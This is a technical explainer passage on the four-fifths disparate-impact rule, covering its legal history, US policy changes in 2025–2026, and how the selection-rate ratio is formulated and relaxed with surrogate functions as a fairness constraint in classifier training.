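A court may also have to decide whom to compare. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, an analyst could compare the number of women firefighters in Brooklyn with the population of either Brooklyn or all of New York City. For a classifier, the obvious group is everyone it scored, which leaves out people who were put off applying. A job advertisement that discouraged all but the best-qualified women might even improve the ratio.

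### From a rule of thumb to a definition

In computer science, the threshold became a definition. *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, says that a dataset "has disparate impact" when

$$\frac{\Pr(C = \text{yes} \mid X = 0)}{\Pr(C = \text{yes} \mid X = 1)} \le 0.8$$

where C is the decision, X = 1 stands for the majority group and X = 0 for the minority. The formula leaves out "generally" and the exceptions. It also compares the minority with the majority instead of with the group that has the highest rate. And it counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as disparate impact, a case that the guidelines leave open.

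In 2017, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues made the fixed threshold adjustable with the "p% rule". A classifier satisfies the rule if the lower of two groups' selection rates is at least p% of the higher. Setting p to 80 gives the four-fifths threshold, and 100 gives demographic parity. When the protected group is selected less often, the corresponding limit on the risk ratio is τ = 100/p. Developers can choose any value of p, which makes the rule easy to use in training, but most values have no basis in the guidelines.

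Software then spread the threshold to people who may never have read the guidelines. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The open-source toolkits among them had a combined total of at least 600,000 downloads. Aequitas also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as the ratio of false positive rates. Audit-AI described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and extended it beyond employment. The seventh toolkit, Fairlearn, calculated a "selection rate ratio" and suggested no threshold, but one data scientist who found none there took the 80% figure from another toolkit.

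Watkins and colleagues object that this practice treats one part of disparate-impact law as the whole. A toolkit that reports "no disparate impact" at a ratio of 0.85 has not checked whether the gap is statistically significant, whether the comparison group is right or whether another model would do as well with less impact. If it reports "disparate impact" at 0.75, it has not accounted for the employer's defence. The objection also applies to remedies. If a ratio below 0.8 is the whole problem, altering the data until the ratio exceeds 0.8 looks like a complete solution, although it may not answer any of the questions a court would ask.

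They also object to the fixed majority group, which need not be the group with the highest selection rate. As an alternative, they propose dividing the lower rate by the higher, so that it no longer matters which group an analyst labels as the majority. (Their range for the ordinary ratio has a slip: it gives the upper limit as 1/(1 − τ), which is 5 for a threshold of 0.8. The correct limit is 1/τ, or 1.25.)

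These objections are convincing against the definition, but less so against using the threshold as a screen. In the guidelines, it serves to identify selection procedures that deserve a closer look. An employer needs only four counts to check it, and can do so long before anyone sues. A false alarm leads to a review, which might find that the sample was too small or that the classifier is well justified. False alarms are common in small samples, but adding a significance test helps distinguish them from real disparities and also catches cases like the very large employer in the table.

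A significance test would also make a poor training constraint on its own, because the gap it allows depends on the sample size, whereas a limit on the ratio means the same thing at any sample size. If 30% of non-protected applicants were accepted, the test would allow a gap of nearly 15 percentage points with 50 protected and 100 non-protected applicants, but would rule out a gap of 0.13 points with a million applicants in each group.

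Developers can calculate and report the ratio without calling it "disparate impact". Watkins and colleagues praise Fairlearn, which calculates the same quantity, and accept that computer scientists can help to establish the statistical evidence. A developer who reports a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 for a classifier, with the counts and the test result, gives a lawyer useful information without offering a legal conclusion.

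### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to give such cases lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). A Justice Department summary of the policy quotes the order as saying that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In December 2025, the department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes with federal funding. The Education Department rescinded its own in July 2026.

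For employment, the most important document is the Office of Legal Counsel's 9 June 2026 opinion for the EEOC. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. Its central argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit will be tempted to adjust its decisions by race, which the Constitution does not allow the government to encourage. The opinion draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city discarded a promotion test because of the racial pattern in its results.

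The opinion keeps the three steps but changes what each requires. The plaintiff must prove, at filing and afterward, that the specific practice caused the disparity. The employer only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. The plaintiff's alternative must work just as well, taking cost into account, and its effectiveness can't be open to reasonable debate. Under these requirements, only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination would be unlawful.

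Under this reading, a classifier trained to predict job performance would probably pass the second step easily. A low ratio would still be some evidence of intent, but it would rarely put an employer in serious difficulty.

*Griggs* is the obvious difficulty for the opinion, because the Supreme Court found a violation there although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. These facts might have made someone suspect the company, but the Court reasoned that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

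The opinion specifically criticises the rules on validation and affirmative action. It complains that an employer relying on one kind of validation study must document 34 "essential" items. It also argues that employers often cannot know whether they have an adverse impact until they analyse their results by group, and that the guidelines therefore bring race into almost every selection procedure. It does not single out the four-fifths threshold.

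The EEOC has begun to act on the same policy. It withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the agency voted 2–1 later that month to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they can show where a group is missing from a workforce. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance warning employers that checks of arrest and conviction records could have a disparate impact.

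Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, gave up disparate-impact cases. It argued that such cases exceeded its authority and in effect required companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC is moving to rescind the Uniform Guidelines through two separate procedures, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). One would withdraw the interpretive parts, with a final rule projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The other would end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnic group, and must first go through public comment. By October 2026, the EEOC had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw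 Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The commission appears not to have published a final rule by early December, so the four-fifths rule is still in the federal regulations. Even after a rescission, other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, as the EEOC acknowledges in its notice.

### What remains in force

Title VII has not changed. The June opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, so judges can reject its reading of the statute. Workers can still bring disparate-impact cases, and employers must still prove job-relatedness and business necessity if the worker succeeds at the first step. In practice, though, workers are less likely to have the EEOC's help in obtaining records and paying for the statistical analysis.

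Losing the guidelines could also hurt some employers. The guidelines describe what a validation study should contain, and courts have long accepted such studies as a way to prove business necessity. The National Law Review says courts may continue to consult those standards and advises employers to keep their records. A company that deletes its applicant data because a federal rule no longer requires keeping it may be unable to rebut a plaintiff's statistics.

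*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that existing civil rights law matters more as employers adopt AI to screen applicants. Under that law, what matters for any screening device is whether it actually measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, points out that this applies to a program that scores résumés as well as to a written test. Burrows sees existing law as one of the few ways to hold employers to account until Congress passes new laws on AI.

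State and local law can be stricter than federal law. Some jurisdictions apply their own disparate-impact standards, and New York City requires employers to publish a version of the ratio. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

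The city's "impact ratio" divides each category's selection rate by that of the category with the highest rate. The employer in the running example would report 1.00 for the non-protected group and 0.60 for the protected one. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women, but may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.60 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant can use the published figure as a starting point for a Title VII case.

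For tools that produce a score, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can give a different ratio from the employer's actual decisions. Suppose the scores in the running example follow a normal distribution in each group, with equal spread. Selection rates of 18% and 30% then imply that about 40% of protected applicants and 55% of non-protected applicants score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.72, while the ratio of the actual selection rates is 0.60.

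## How is the ratio written as a constraint on a classifier?

In symbols, the task in constrained training is to find the scoring function h with the lowest loss, L(h), that keeps the risk ratio within the limit τ:

$$\min_h L(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{b}{a} \le \tau$$

Here a and b are the selection rates of the protected and non-protected groups, and both depend on h. Setting τ to 1.25 gives the four-fifths threshold. Rearranging turns the quotient into a weighted sum, which is easier to work with.

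### From a quotient to a weighted sum

Multiplying both sides by a and rearranging gives

$$b - \tau a \le 0$$

This constraint is linear in the two rates because it only multiplies each by a fixed number and adds the results. For the employer in the running example, the left side is 0.30 − 1.25 × 0.18 = 0.075, which violates the constraint because it is positive. With a protected rate of 18%, the non-protected rate can be at most 22.5%, and the actual rate of 30% is 7.5 percentage points higher.

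In the linear form, each decision has a fixed effect. Accepting one more of the 500 protected applicants lowers the left side by 1.25/500, or 0.0025, and refusing one more of the 1,000 non-protected applicants lowers it by 0.001. The employer could therefore remove the excess of 0.075 by accepting 30 more protected applicants, by refusing 75 more non-protected ones, or by doing some of both, such as accepting 10 more and refusing 50 more. The loss function determines which of these options training selects. The effect of a single decision on the ratio itself depends on how many applicants are already accepted. A 91st protected acceptance would lower the ratio from 1.67 to 1.65, but with only 10 protected acceptances, an 11th would lower it from 15 to 13.6.

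The linear form also covers the case where b/a is undefined because the classifier accepts no protected applicants. The inequality then becomes b ≤ 0, so the classifier violates the constraint unless it also rejects everyone else.

One drawback is that the size of a violation no longer shows how far the ratio exceeds its limit. Optimisation software usually accepts a solution that meets a constraint to within a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the ratio can be as high as 1.25 + 0.01/a, which is 1.29 when the protected group's selection rate is 24% but 1.75 when it is 2%. An employer that selects only a small share of applicants therefore needs a much smaller tolerance.

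A limit on the risk difference has the same form, but with equal weights and a constant:

$$b - a - d \le 0$$

where d is the largest gap allowed. Wu and colleagues give 0.05 as an example, and attribute it to British legislation on sex discrimination from 1975. With that limit and τ at 1.25, the two constraints agree when the rates are 20% and 25%. If the protected rate is lower than 20%, the ratio constraint is stricter, and if it is higher, the difference constraint is.

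### Making all the weights positive

The weight on a is negative, which causes trouble once training replaces the rates with smoother functions. Suppose that the replacement overestimates a. Then −τa comes out too low, and part of the violation disappears from view. The remedy is to use the protected group's refusal rate, r = 1 − a, instead:

$$b + \tau r \le \tau$$

Both weights are now positive, so overestimating either rate makes the constraint look harder to meet. For the employer, the left side is 0.30 + 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.325, which exceeds 1.25 by 0.075, as before.

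Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) use this substitution for many kinds of requirement in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*. In their worked example, they require precision, the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct, to exceed 90%. They multiply both sides by the denominator and replace an acceptance rate with a refusal rate wherever its weight is negative.

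The fairness constraint can also require one group's selection rate to be at least κ times the other's, or a ≥ κb, where κ = 1/τ. For the four-fifths rule, κ is 0.8. This is the constraint b ≤ τa with both sides multiplied by κ. In the example, κb is 24% and the protected group's rate, a, is 18%, so the shortfall κb − a is 0.06.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, reach the same inequality by treating the classifier as if it were guessing each applicant's group. An acceptance counts as a guess of "non-protected" and a refusal as a guess of "protected". The guess is wrong when the classifier refuses a non-protected applicant or accepts a protected one. They give these errors weights of 1 − c and c, where c = 1/(1 + κ), and show that the disparate-impact ratio is at least κ exactly when

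$$(1-c)(1-b) + c\,a \ge 1-c$$

So a classifier that meets the limit must be fairly bad at guessing people's groups. At κ = 0.8, c is about 0.56 and the weighted error must be at least 0.444. The employer's classifier has a weighted error of 0.411, so it separates the groups too well to meet the limit. For the risk difference, the two errors have equal weight whatever the limit.

Goh and colleagues warn that, for randomised classifiers, the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Suppose an employer uses each of two models with probability one half. Both accept 30% of non-protected applicants, but one accepts 10% of protected applicants and the other 38%. The average protected rate is 24%, so the linear constraint holds exactly at τ = 1.25, even though the models' own risk ratios are 3 and 0.79. If the employer picks a model at random for each applicant, the overall ratio should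 be close to 1.25 in a large pool. If it picks one model at random and uses it for everyone, the ratio will be near 3 half the time.

The constraint is still not linear in the classifier's parameters. *Fairness Constraints* (2015), the paper in which Zafar and colleagues set out the p% rule, therefore replaces the rule with a proxy during training.

### Limiting the ratio in both directions

The constraint b − τa ≤ 0 does not limit how far the protected group's acceptance rate can exceed the non-protected group's. A classifier that accepts 60% of protected applicants and 10% of non-protected ones has a left side of −0.65, so it satisfies the constraint. Zhang and colleagues criticise Goh and colleagues' constraint for this, saying that it "cannot avoid reverse bias". Their own constraint on the risk difference limits disparity in both directions, but their risk-ratio constraint also limits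 it in only one.

Preventing bias the other way takes another inequality, with the groups swapped:

$$a - \tau b \le 0$$

Together, the two inequalities keep b/a between 1/τ and τ, or between 0.8 and 1.25 for the four-fifths threshold. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) uses a pair of this kind, in which each group's rate must be at least δ times the other's, and takes the larger left side as the violation. With δ = 0.8, the left sides for the running example are 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.06 and 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.156, so the violation is 0.06. A classifier can't break both inequalities at once, because only the lower rate can be less than 80% of the other.

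If the best unconstrained classifier favours the non-protected group too much, the added inequality often makes no difference, because training tends to stop at the limit set by the first inequality. The added inequality does matter when the training labels favour the protected group or when an approximate method overshoots. A developer who wants to follow the American guidelines needs both inequalities, because the guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest rate. With more than two groups, there is one inequality for each ordered pair, so four groups need twelve.

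Menon and Williamson's two-sided version instead applies the same minimum to the disparate-impact ratios of a classifier and its opposite, which accepts everyone the original refuses. The protected group's acceptance rate and refusal rate must therefore each be at least that fraction of the other group's. If the employer's rates were reversed, with 30% of protected applicants accepted and 18% of non-protected ones, the protected group's refusal rate would be 70/82, or 0.85, of the other group's, so the classifier would pass at 0.8. It would fail Khatti and colleagues' test, because the non-protected acceptance rate is only 0.6 of the protected one.

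### One average over all applicants

So far, each rate has been an average over one group. Wu and colleagues instead write their constraints as a single average over the whole population, the same form as an ordinary training loss. This requires two more quantities. The first, p, is the share of all applicants who are non-protected, which is 1,000/1,500, or two thirds, in the running example. The second, η(x), is the probability that an applicant with profile x is non-protected, where a profile is all the information the classifier is given about a person.

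Bayes' rule connects these to the selection rates. The share of non-protected people who have profile x is

$$P(x \mid s^+) = \frac{\eta(x)}{p}\,P(x)$$

Adding this up over every profile that the classifier accepts gives b. The matching calculation for protected people, over every profile that it refuses, gives r:

$$b = E\left[\frac{\eta(x)}{p}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)>0\}\right], \qquad r = E\left[\frac{1-\eta(x)}{1-p}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\le 0\}\right]$$

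where E stands for the average over all applicants. Substituting both into b + τr − τ ≤ 0 gives the population form:

$$E\left[\frac{\eta(x)}{p}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)>0\} + \tau\,\frac{1-\eta(x)}{1-p}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\le 0\}\right] - \tau \le 0$$

If the records show each person's group, the average can use η = 1 for non-protected applicants and η = 0 for protected ones. Each non-protected acceptance then counts as 1/(2/3), or 1.5, and each protected refusal counts as 1.25/(1/3), or 3.75. With these weights, the 300 acceptances and 410 refusals add up to 1,987.5. Dividing by 1,500 gives 1.325, and subtracting 1.25 leaves 0.075, as before.

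Using the true η gives the same total as counting the non-protected applicants directly. If 24 non-protected and 6 protected applicants share a profile, η is 0.8, and accepting all 30 adds 30 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 36. Counting only the 24 non-protected applicants, at 1.5 each, also gives 36.

The indicator for refusals should include scores of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues write h(x) < 0 in their formula for the risk difference, which leaves out anyone whose score is exactly on the threshold. This rarely matters when scores can take any value, but it can matter when they are whole numbers, such as test points minus a cut-off.

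### A misprint in the published constraint

The risk-ratio constraint that Wu and colleagues print has h(x) > 0 in both indicators:

$$E\left[\frac{\eta(x)}{p}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)>0\} + \tau\,\frac{1-\eta(x)}{1-p}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)>0\}\right] - \tau \le 0$$

An earlier version of the work, by the same three researchers (Zhang and colleagues), contains the same formula. The formula is probably a slip, since both papers present it as similar to their risk difference formula, which correctly pairs acceptances in one group with refusals in the other.

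The printed left side equals b + τa − τ. For the running example, this is 0.30 + 0.225 − 1.25, or −0.725, so the constraint would pass a classifier with a disparate-impact ratio of 0.6. Other classifiers show how little the formula has to do with disparity (τ is 1.25 throughout):

| Classifier | Risk ratio | Correct left side | Printed left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 18% of protected and 30% of non-protected applicants | 1.67 | 0.075, fails | −0.725, passes |
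| Accepts every non-protected applicant and no protected ones | undefined | 1.00, fails | −0.25, passes |
| Accepts 60% of each group | 1 | −0.15, passes | 0.10, fails |
| Accepts everyone | 1 | −0.25, passes | 1.00, fails |

The printed version limits a weighted total of acceptances, in which protected acceptances count more. A program trained with this risk-ratio formula could meet the limit by rejecting more protected applicants. The misprint doesn't affect the results of either paper, because the experiments in both use the risk difference.

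The formula can keep h(x) > 0 in both places if the plus sign becomes a minus and the final −τ goes:

$$E\left[\left(\frac{\eta(x)}{p} - \tau\,\frac{1-\eta(x)}{1-p}\right)\mathbf{1}\{h(x)>0\}\right] \le 0$$

This is the constraint b − τa ≤ 0 again. The expression in round brackets is each accepted profile's contribution, and its sign shows whether accepting people with that profile makes the constraint harder or easier to meet.

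### When is no constraint needed?

In some datasets, the groups are so alike that no classifier could treat them very differently. A developer could then train without a constraint, which is simpler and avoids any loss of accuracy from imposing one.

Wu and colleagues give a test for the risk difference. They construct the classifier with the largest possible difference, which accepts a profile x whenever η(x) ≥ p. This means that the share of non-protected people among applicants with that profile is at least as high as their share among all applicants. The classifier that makes the opposite decisions has the smallest possible difference, which is the same number with a minus sign. If both classifiers are within the limit, so is every other classifier.

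They tried this on Adult, a set of census records, and on Dutch, a similar set from the Netherlands, with sex as the protected attribute. The largest possible difference was 0.967 on Adult, where some rule could accept nearly all of one sex and almost none of the other, and 0.516 on Dutch. Both are far above a limit of 0.05. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way had much smaller differences, 0.316 to 0.447 on Adult and 0.144 to 0.185 on Dutch, but still exceeded the limit. The only dataset that passed was a version of Adult in which the researchers had reduced every attribute to two values and shuffled the sexes at random. Its largest possible difference was 0.046.

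Both papers say that the criterion extends to the risk ratio, but neither derives the extension. The ratio turns out to have a simple condition of its own. Every classifier satisfies b ≤ τa exactly when

$$\frac{P(x \mid s^+)}{P(x \mid s^-)} \le \tau \quad \text{for every profile } x$$

In other words, no profile may be more than τ times as common in the non-protected group as in the protected group.

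The condition is sufficient because a classifier's acceptance rate for a group is the sum of the shares of that group with each accepted profile. This sum is b for the non-protected group and a for the protected group. If each term in b is at most τ times the matching term in a, then b is at most τa. The condition is also necessary, because if one profile breaks it, a classifier that accepts only people with that profile has a risk ratio above τ.

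This is an instance of a general result. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that for any two distributions P and Q, the largest value of P(A)/Q(A) over all sets A equals the largest ratio at a single point. (For continuous data, the largest ratio is taken after excluding points that together have zero probability.) The paper also shows that processing the data can't increase this maximum, even if the processing is random, so the condition also covers randomised classifiers.

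Zhang and colleagues' admissions example meets the condition. With women as the protected group, the ratio is 1.06 for high grades and 0.94 for low ones. Both are below 1.25, so any admissions rule based on these grades meets the four-fifths threshold for women. Both are also above 0.8, so the rule meets the threshold for men too.

Real data will seldom meet the condition. In terms of η, it requires

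$$\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} \le \tau\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With two thirds of applicants non-protected, the right side is 2.5, so no profile may be more than 71.4% non-protected. A limit in both directions also rules out profiles less than 61.5% non-protected. If the classifier uses group membership itself, every profile contains only one group, so the condition always fails.

A rare profile can violate the ratio condition while hardly affecting the risk difference. Suppose that 1% of non-protected applicants and 0.1% of protected ones hold a certain certificate, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The largest possible risk difference is 0.9 percentage points, so the data pass Wu and colleagues' test at a limit of 5 points. But an employer that accepted only certificate holders would have a risk ratio of 10.

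The selection rate also matters in an earlier test from *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, which measures how well anyone could guess an applicant's group from the other data. It uses the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups, which is 0.5 for a coin toss. The paper's theorem links a breach of the four-fifths limit to a balanced error rate of 0.5 − β/8 or less, where β is the share of the protected group that the classifier selects. At a β of 18%, this error threshold is 0.4775. At 2% it is 0.4975, so a rule that guesses the group barely better than a coin toss is enough to flag the data. Menon and Williamson object that the error threshold depends on the classifier as well as the four-fifths limit. It does so because the balanced error rate measures the difference between two selection rates, not their ratio.

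An employer that knows it will accept a reasonable share of applicants can use a weaker condition. In the certificate example, suppose it must accept at least 20% of protected applicants. The risk ratio is highest if it accepts all the certificate holders and fills the remaining places from applicants without a certificate. The acceptance rate for non-protected applicants is then about 20.7%, which gives a risk ratio of only 1.04.

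Either version is hard to check on real records when profiles are detailed, because few applicants share each one. If two thirds of the pool is non-protected and a profile is unrelated to group membership, there is still a 13% chance that five applicants who share it are all non-protected, which makes the measured ratio for that profile infinite. Merging similar profiles gives steadier estimates, but the result then applies only to classifiers that treat everyone in a merged profile alike.

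## Why can gradient descent not use the constraint as it stands?

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly calculates the gradient, which is a list of how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A selection rate has no useful gradient because it is calculated by counting decisions, and a small change in a parameter usually changes no decision.

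Suppose the employer that adds two points to a test result for each year of experience lowers the bonus to 1.99 points. Even an applicant with 40 years' experience loses only 0.4 points. If test results are whole numbers, every successful applicant was at least one point above the cut-off, so all of them are still selected. The selection rates stay at 18% and 30%, and b − τa stays at 0.075.

The indicator function is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps and has no slope. If a developer adds b − τa to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ (a Lagrange multiplier), the added term contributes zero to the gradient however large λ is, and training runs as if there were no constraint. Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, say that such discontinuities make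 gradient-based methods "inapplicable or ineffective".

A larger change would move some applicants across the threshold. The employer could try 1.5 points a year, recount the acceptances and estimate a slope from the difference. This method is practical with two parameters, but a network with a million parameters would need a million recounts for every step.

Some methods alternate between adjusting the parameters and adjusting λ. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) points out that only the parameter step needs a gradient. These methods can therefore use a smoother function to adjust the parameters and still use the true rates to decide whether to raise or lower λ.

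### Smoother functions in place of the step

The usual remedy is to replace the indicator with a surrogate, φ, that has a nonzero slope where the indicator is flat. Each group's selection rate then becomes the average of φ(h(x)) over that group. The table gives the values of some common surrogates for a score t well below, just below, just above and well above the threshold.

| Function | Formula | t = −5 | t = −0.25 | t = 0.25 | t = 5 |
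|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 if t > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | t | −5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Hinge | max(t + 1, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 6 |
| Scaled log-sigmoid | ln(1 + eᵗ)/ln 2 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 7.22 |
| Ramp | min(max(t + 0.5, 0), 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Steep sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ᵗ) | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

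The linear surrogate is the score itself, so a group's selection rate becomes its mean score. Zafar and colleagues' constraint is equivalent to using this surrogate, but they write it as a limit on the covariance between group membership and score. Khatti and colleagues show that this covariance equals the difference between the groups' mean scores multiplied by $n_- n_+/n^2$, where $n_-$ and $n_+$ are the sizes of the two groups and $n$ is their total. For 500 protected and 1,000 non-protected applicants, the factor is 2/9, so a 9-point gap between the mean scores gives a covariance of 2.

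That figure does not show which covariance corresponds to a risk ratio of four-fifths. According to Wu and colleagues, Zafar and colleagues start from the covariance of an unconstrained classifier and multiply it by a factor between 0 and 1. Users then have to try different factors until the real disparity is small enough.

A mean score is also sensitive to extreme values. In the linear version of b − τa, one protected applicant with a score of 1,000 lowers the left side by 1.25 × 1,000/500, or 2.5. Accepting that applicant lowers the true left side by only 0.0025. Training can therefore appear to make a lot of progress on the constraint by inflating a few scores.

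Bendekgey and Sudderth prove that adding the difference between two surrogate rates, weighted by λ, to the training loss can ruin a model. This can happen when the surrogate is unbounded, as the linear one is, and a feature's average differs between the groups in the right direction. Once λ exceeds a critical value, training can lower the total without limit by making a single parameter ever larger, whatever that does to the predictions. In the Adult census records, a feature that marks jobs in protective services, held by 4% of people, has this effect once λ exceeds about 0.066. In a synthetic example, adding one extreme outlier reduced the accuracy of a model trained with the linear surrogate from 74% to 53%.

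The ramp and the sigmoid avoid this because no applicant can count as more than one acceptance. Their weakness is that they are flat, or nearly flat, away from the cut-off. The ramp slopes only for scores between −0.5 and 0.5, so if the employer's scores are whole numbers of points, only applicants exactly at the cut-off are on the slope. Dividing all scores by ten would put everyone less than five points from the cut-off on the slope, without changing any decision.

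The sigmoid's slope is never zero, but it falls from 0.25 at the threshold to less than 0.007 at a score of 5. Making the sigmoid ten times steeper brings it closer to the indicator and raises the slope at the threshold to 2.5. At a score of 1, however, the slope drops from about 0.2 to less than 0.0005, so applicants only moderately far from the threshold hardly affect the gradient.

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off for its surrogate, tanh(c · max(0, t)), which is exactly 0 for refusals and rises towards 1 for acceptances. A larger c gives a better fit but a worse gradient. Khatti and colleagues found that steeper surrogates did not make training harder, even with a scaling factor of 50. However, their main experiments used the whole dataset at every step, so the gradient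 depended less on whether a batch happened to include a few people near the threshold.

Bendekgey and Sudderth report that training took about ten times as long to converge with surrogates that have corners as with the smooth log-sigmoid. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on large image and text datasets. They suspect it led to more local optima, solutions that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) notes that any surrogate other than the indicator itself leaves some gap between the constraint in training and the true one.

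### One rate has a minus sign

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If the loss and the constraint are both convex, every local optimum is also a global one, so standard software can reliably find the best solution. Logistic regression already has a convex loss, so only the constraint would still need to be convex.

The minus sign in b − τa keeps it from being convex, even if the hinge, which is convex, replaces the indicator in both rates. Each non-protected applicant adds a convex term, but each protected applicant adds −1.25 times the hinge (leaving out the division by group size). That term is 0 at scores of −3 and −1, and −2.5 at a score of 1. The line joining the points at −3 and 1 is at −1.25 when the score is −1, so it passes below the graph, which cannot happen with a convex function.

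A concave surrogate would make the terms for protected applicants convex but those for non-protected applicants concave. Only straight lines are both convex and concave, so the linear surrogate keeps the constraint convex, but no curved function can do so if it replaces both indicators.

Wu and colleagues get around this by using two functions, a convex one, κ, where the weight is positive and a concave one, δ, where it is negative. They work this out for the risk difference and say that it extends to the risk ratio. For the ratio, the constraint becomes

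$$\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in s^+}\kappa(h(x_i)) \;-\; \frac{\tau}{n_-}\sum_{i \in s^-}\delta(h(x_i)) \;\le\; c$$

where c is a limit that allows for the surrogates' errors. They list three pairs:

| Pair | κ(t), convex | δ(t), concave |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(t + 1, 0) | min(t, 1) |
| Square | (t + 1)² | 1 − (1 − t)² |
| Exponential | eᵗ | 1 − e⁻ᵗ |

In every pair, δ(t) equals 1 − κ(−t). Using δ for protected acceptances is therefore the same as using κ for protected refusals, which is why the form b + τr ≤ τ can be written with only one convex function. To also limit the ratio in the other direction, a developer adds the expression a − τb, applying κ to the protected group and δ to the non-protected group.

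Bendekgey and Sudderth use the refusal form for the risk difference, with the log-sigmoid in both terms. Neither term can fall below zero, so inflating a few scores can't lower the total without limit. Bendekgey and Sudderth include only the direction in which the unconstrained classifier is unfair.

Convexity also requires scores that are linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression. A neural network's scores are not, so the problem is non-convex with any surrogate, and there is less reason to accept the hinge's poor fit. Linear models can use non-convex surrogates too. One approach splits the constraint into a convex part and a concave part, replaces the concave part with a linear approximation at the current parameters, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. This procedure may stop at a local optimum. *SLIDE* (2022) proposes a non-convex surrogate that never exceeds the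 indicator and can be split this way, but reports that ordinary gradient descent also worked well.

### The surrogate's height matters

Adding a constant k to a surrogate raises both groups' rates by k. In the risk difference, the two constants cancel. In b − τa, they leave

$$k - \tau k = (1 - \tau)k$$

When τ is 1.25, this is −0.25k. A surrogate with the right shape but a constant offset therefore enforces a different limit on the ratio.

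The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(t), has the same S-shape as the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1. For scores far from the threshold, it counts each acceptance as 1 and each refusal as −1, so a selection rate of 30% for the non-protected group becomes 0.30 − 0.70, or −0.4. The constraint then requires the protected group's average to be at least −0.4/1.25, or −0.32. This corresponds to a selection rate of at least 34%, whereas the four-fifths rule requires only 24%. Whenever the non-protected rate is below 50%, this constraint forces the classifier to select protected applicants at a higher rate than non-protected ones. Using (1 + tanh(t))/2, which runs from 0 to 1, fixes the problem.

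The linear surrogate can't be corrected so simply, because it has no upper or lower limit to match to 1 and 0. Suppose two groups have identical scores, with a mean of −6 because the employer refuses most people. The left side is −6 + 7.5 = 1.5, which violates the constraint even though the employer treats the groups alike. If the mean were 6, the left side would be −1.5 and the constraint would hold. A limit on the covariance doesn't have this problem, because the covariance depends only on the difference between the means.

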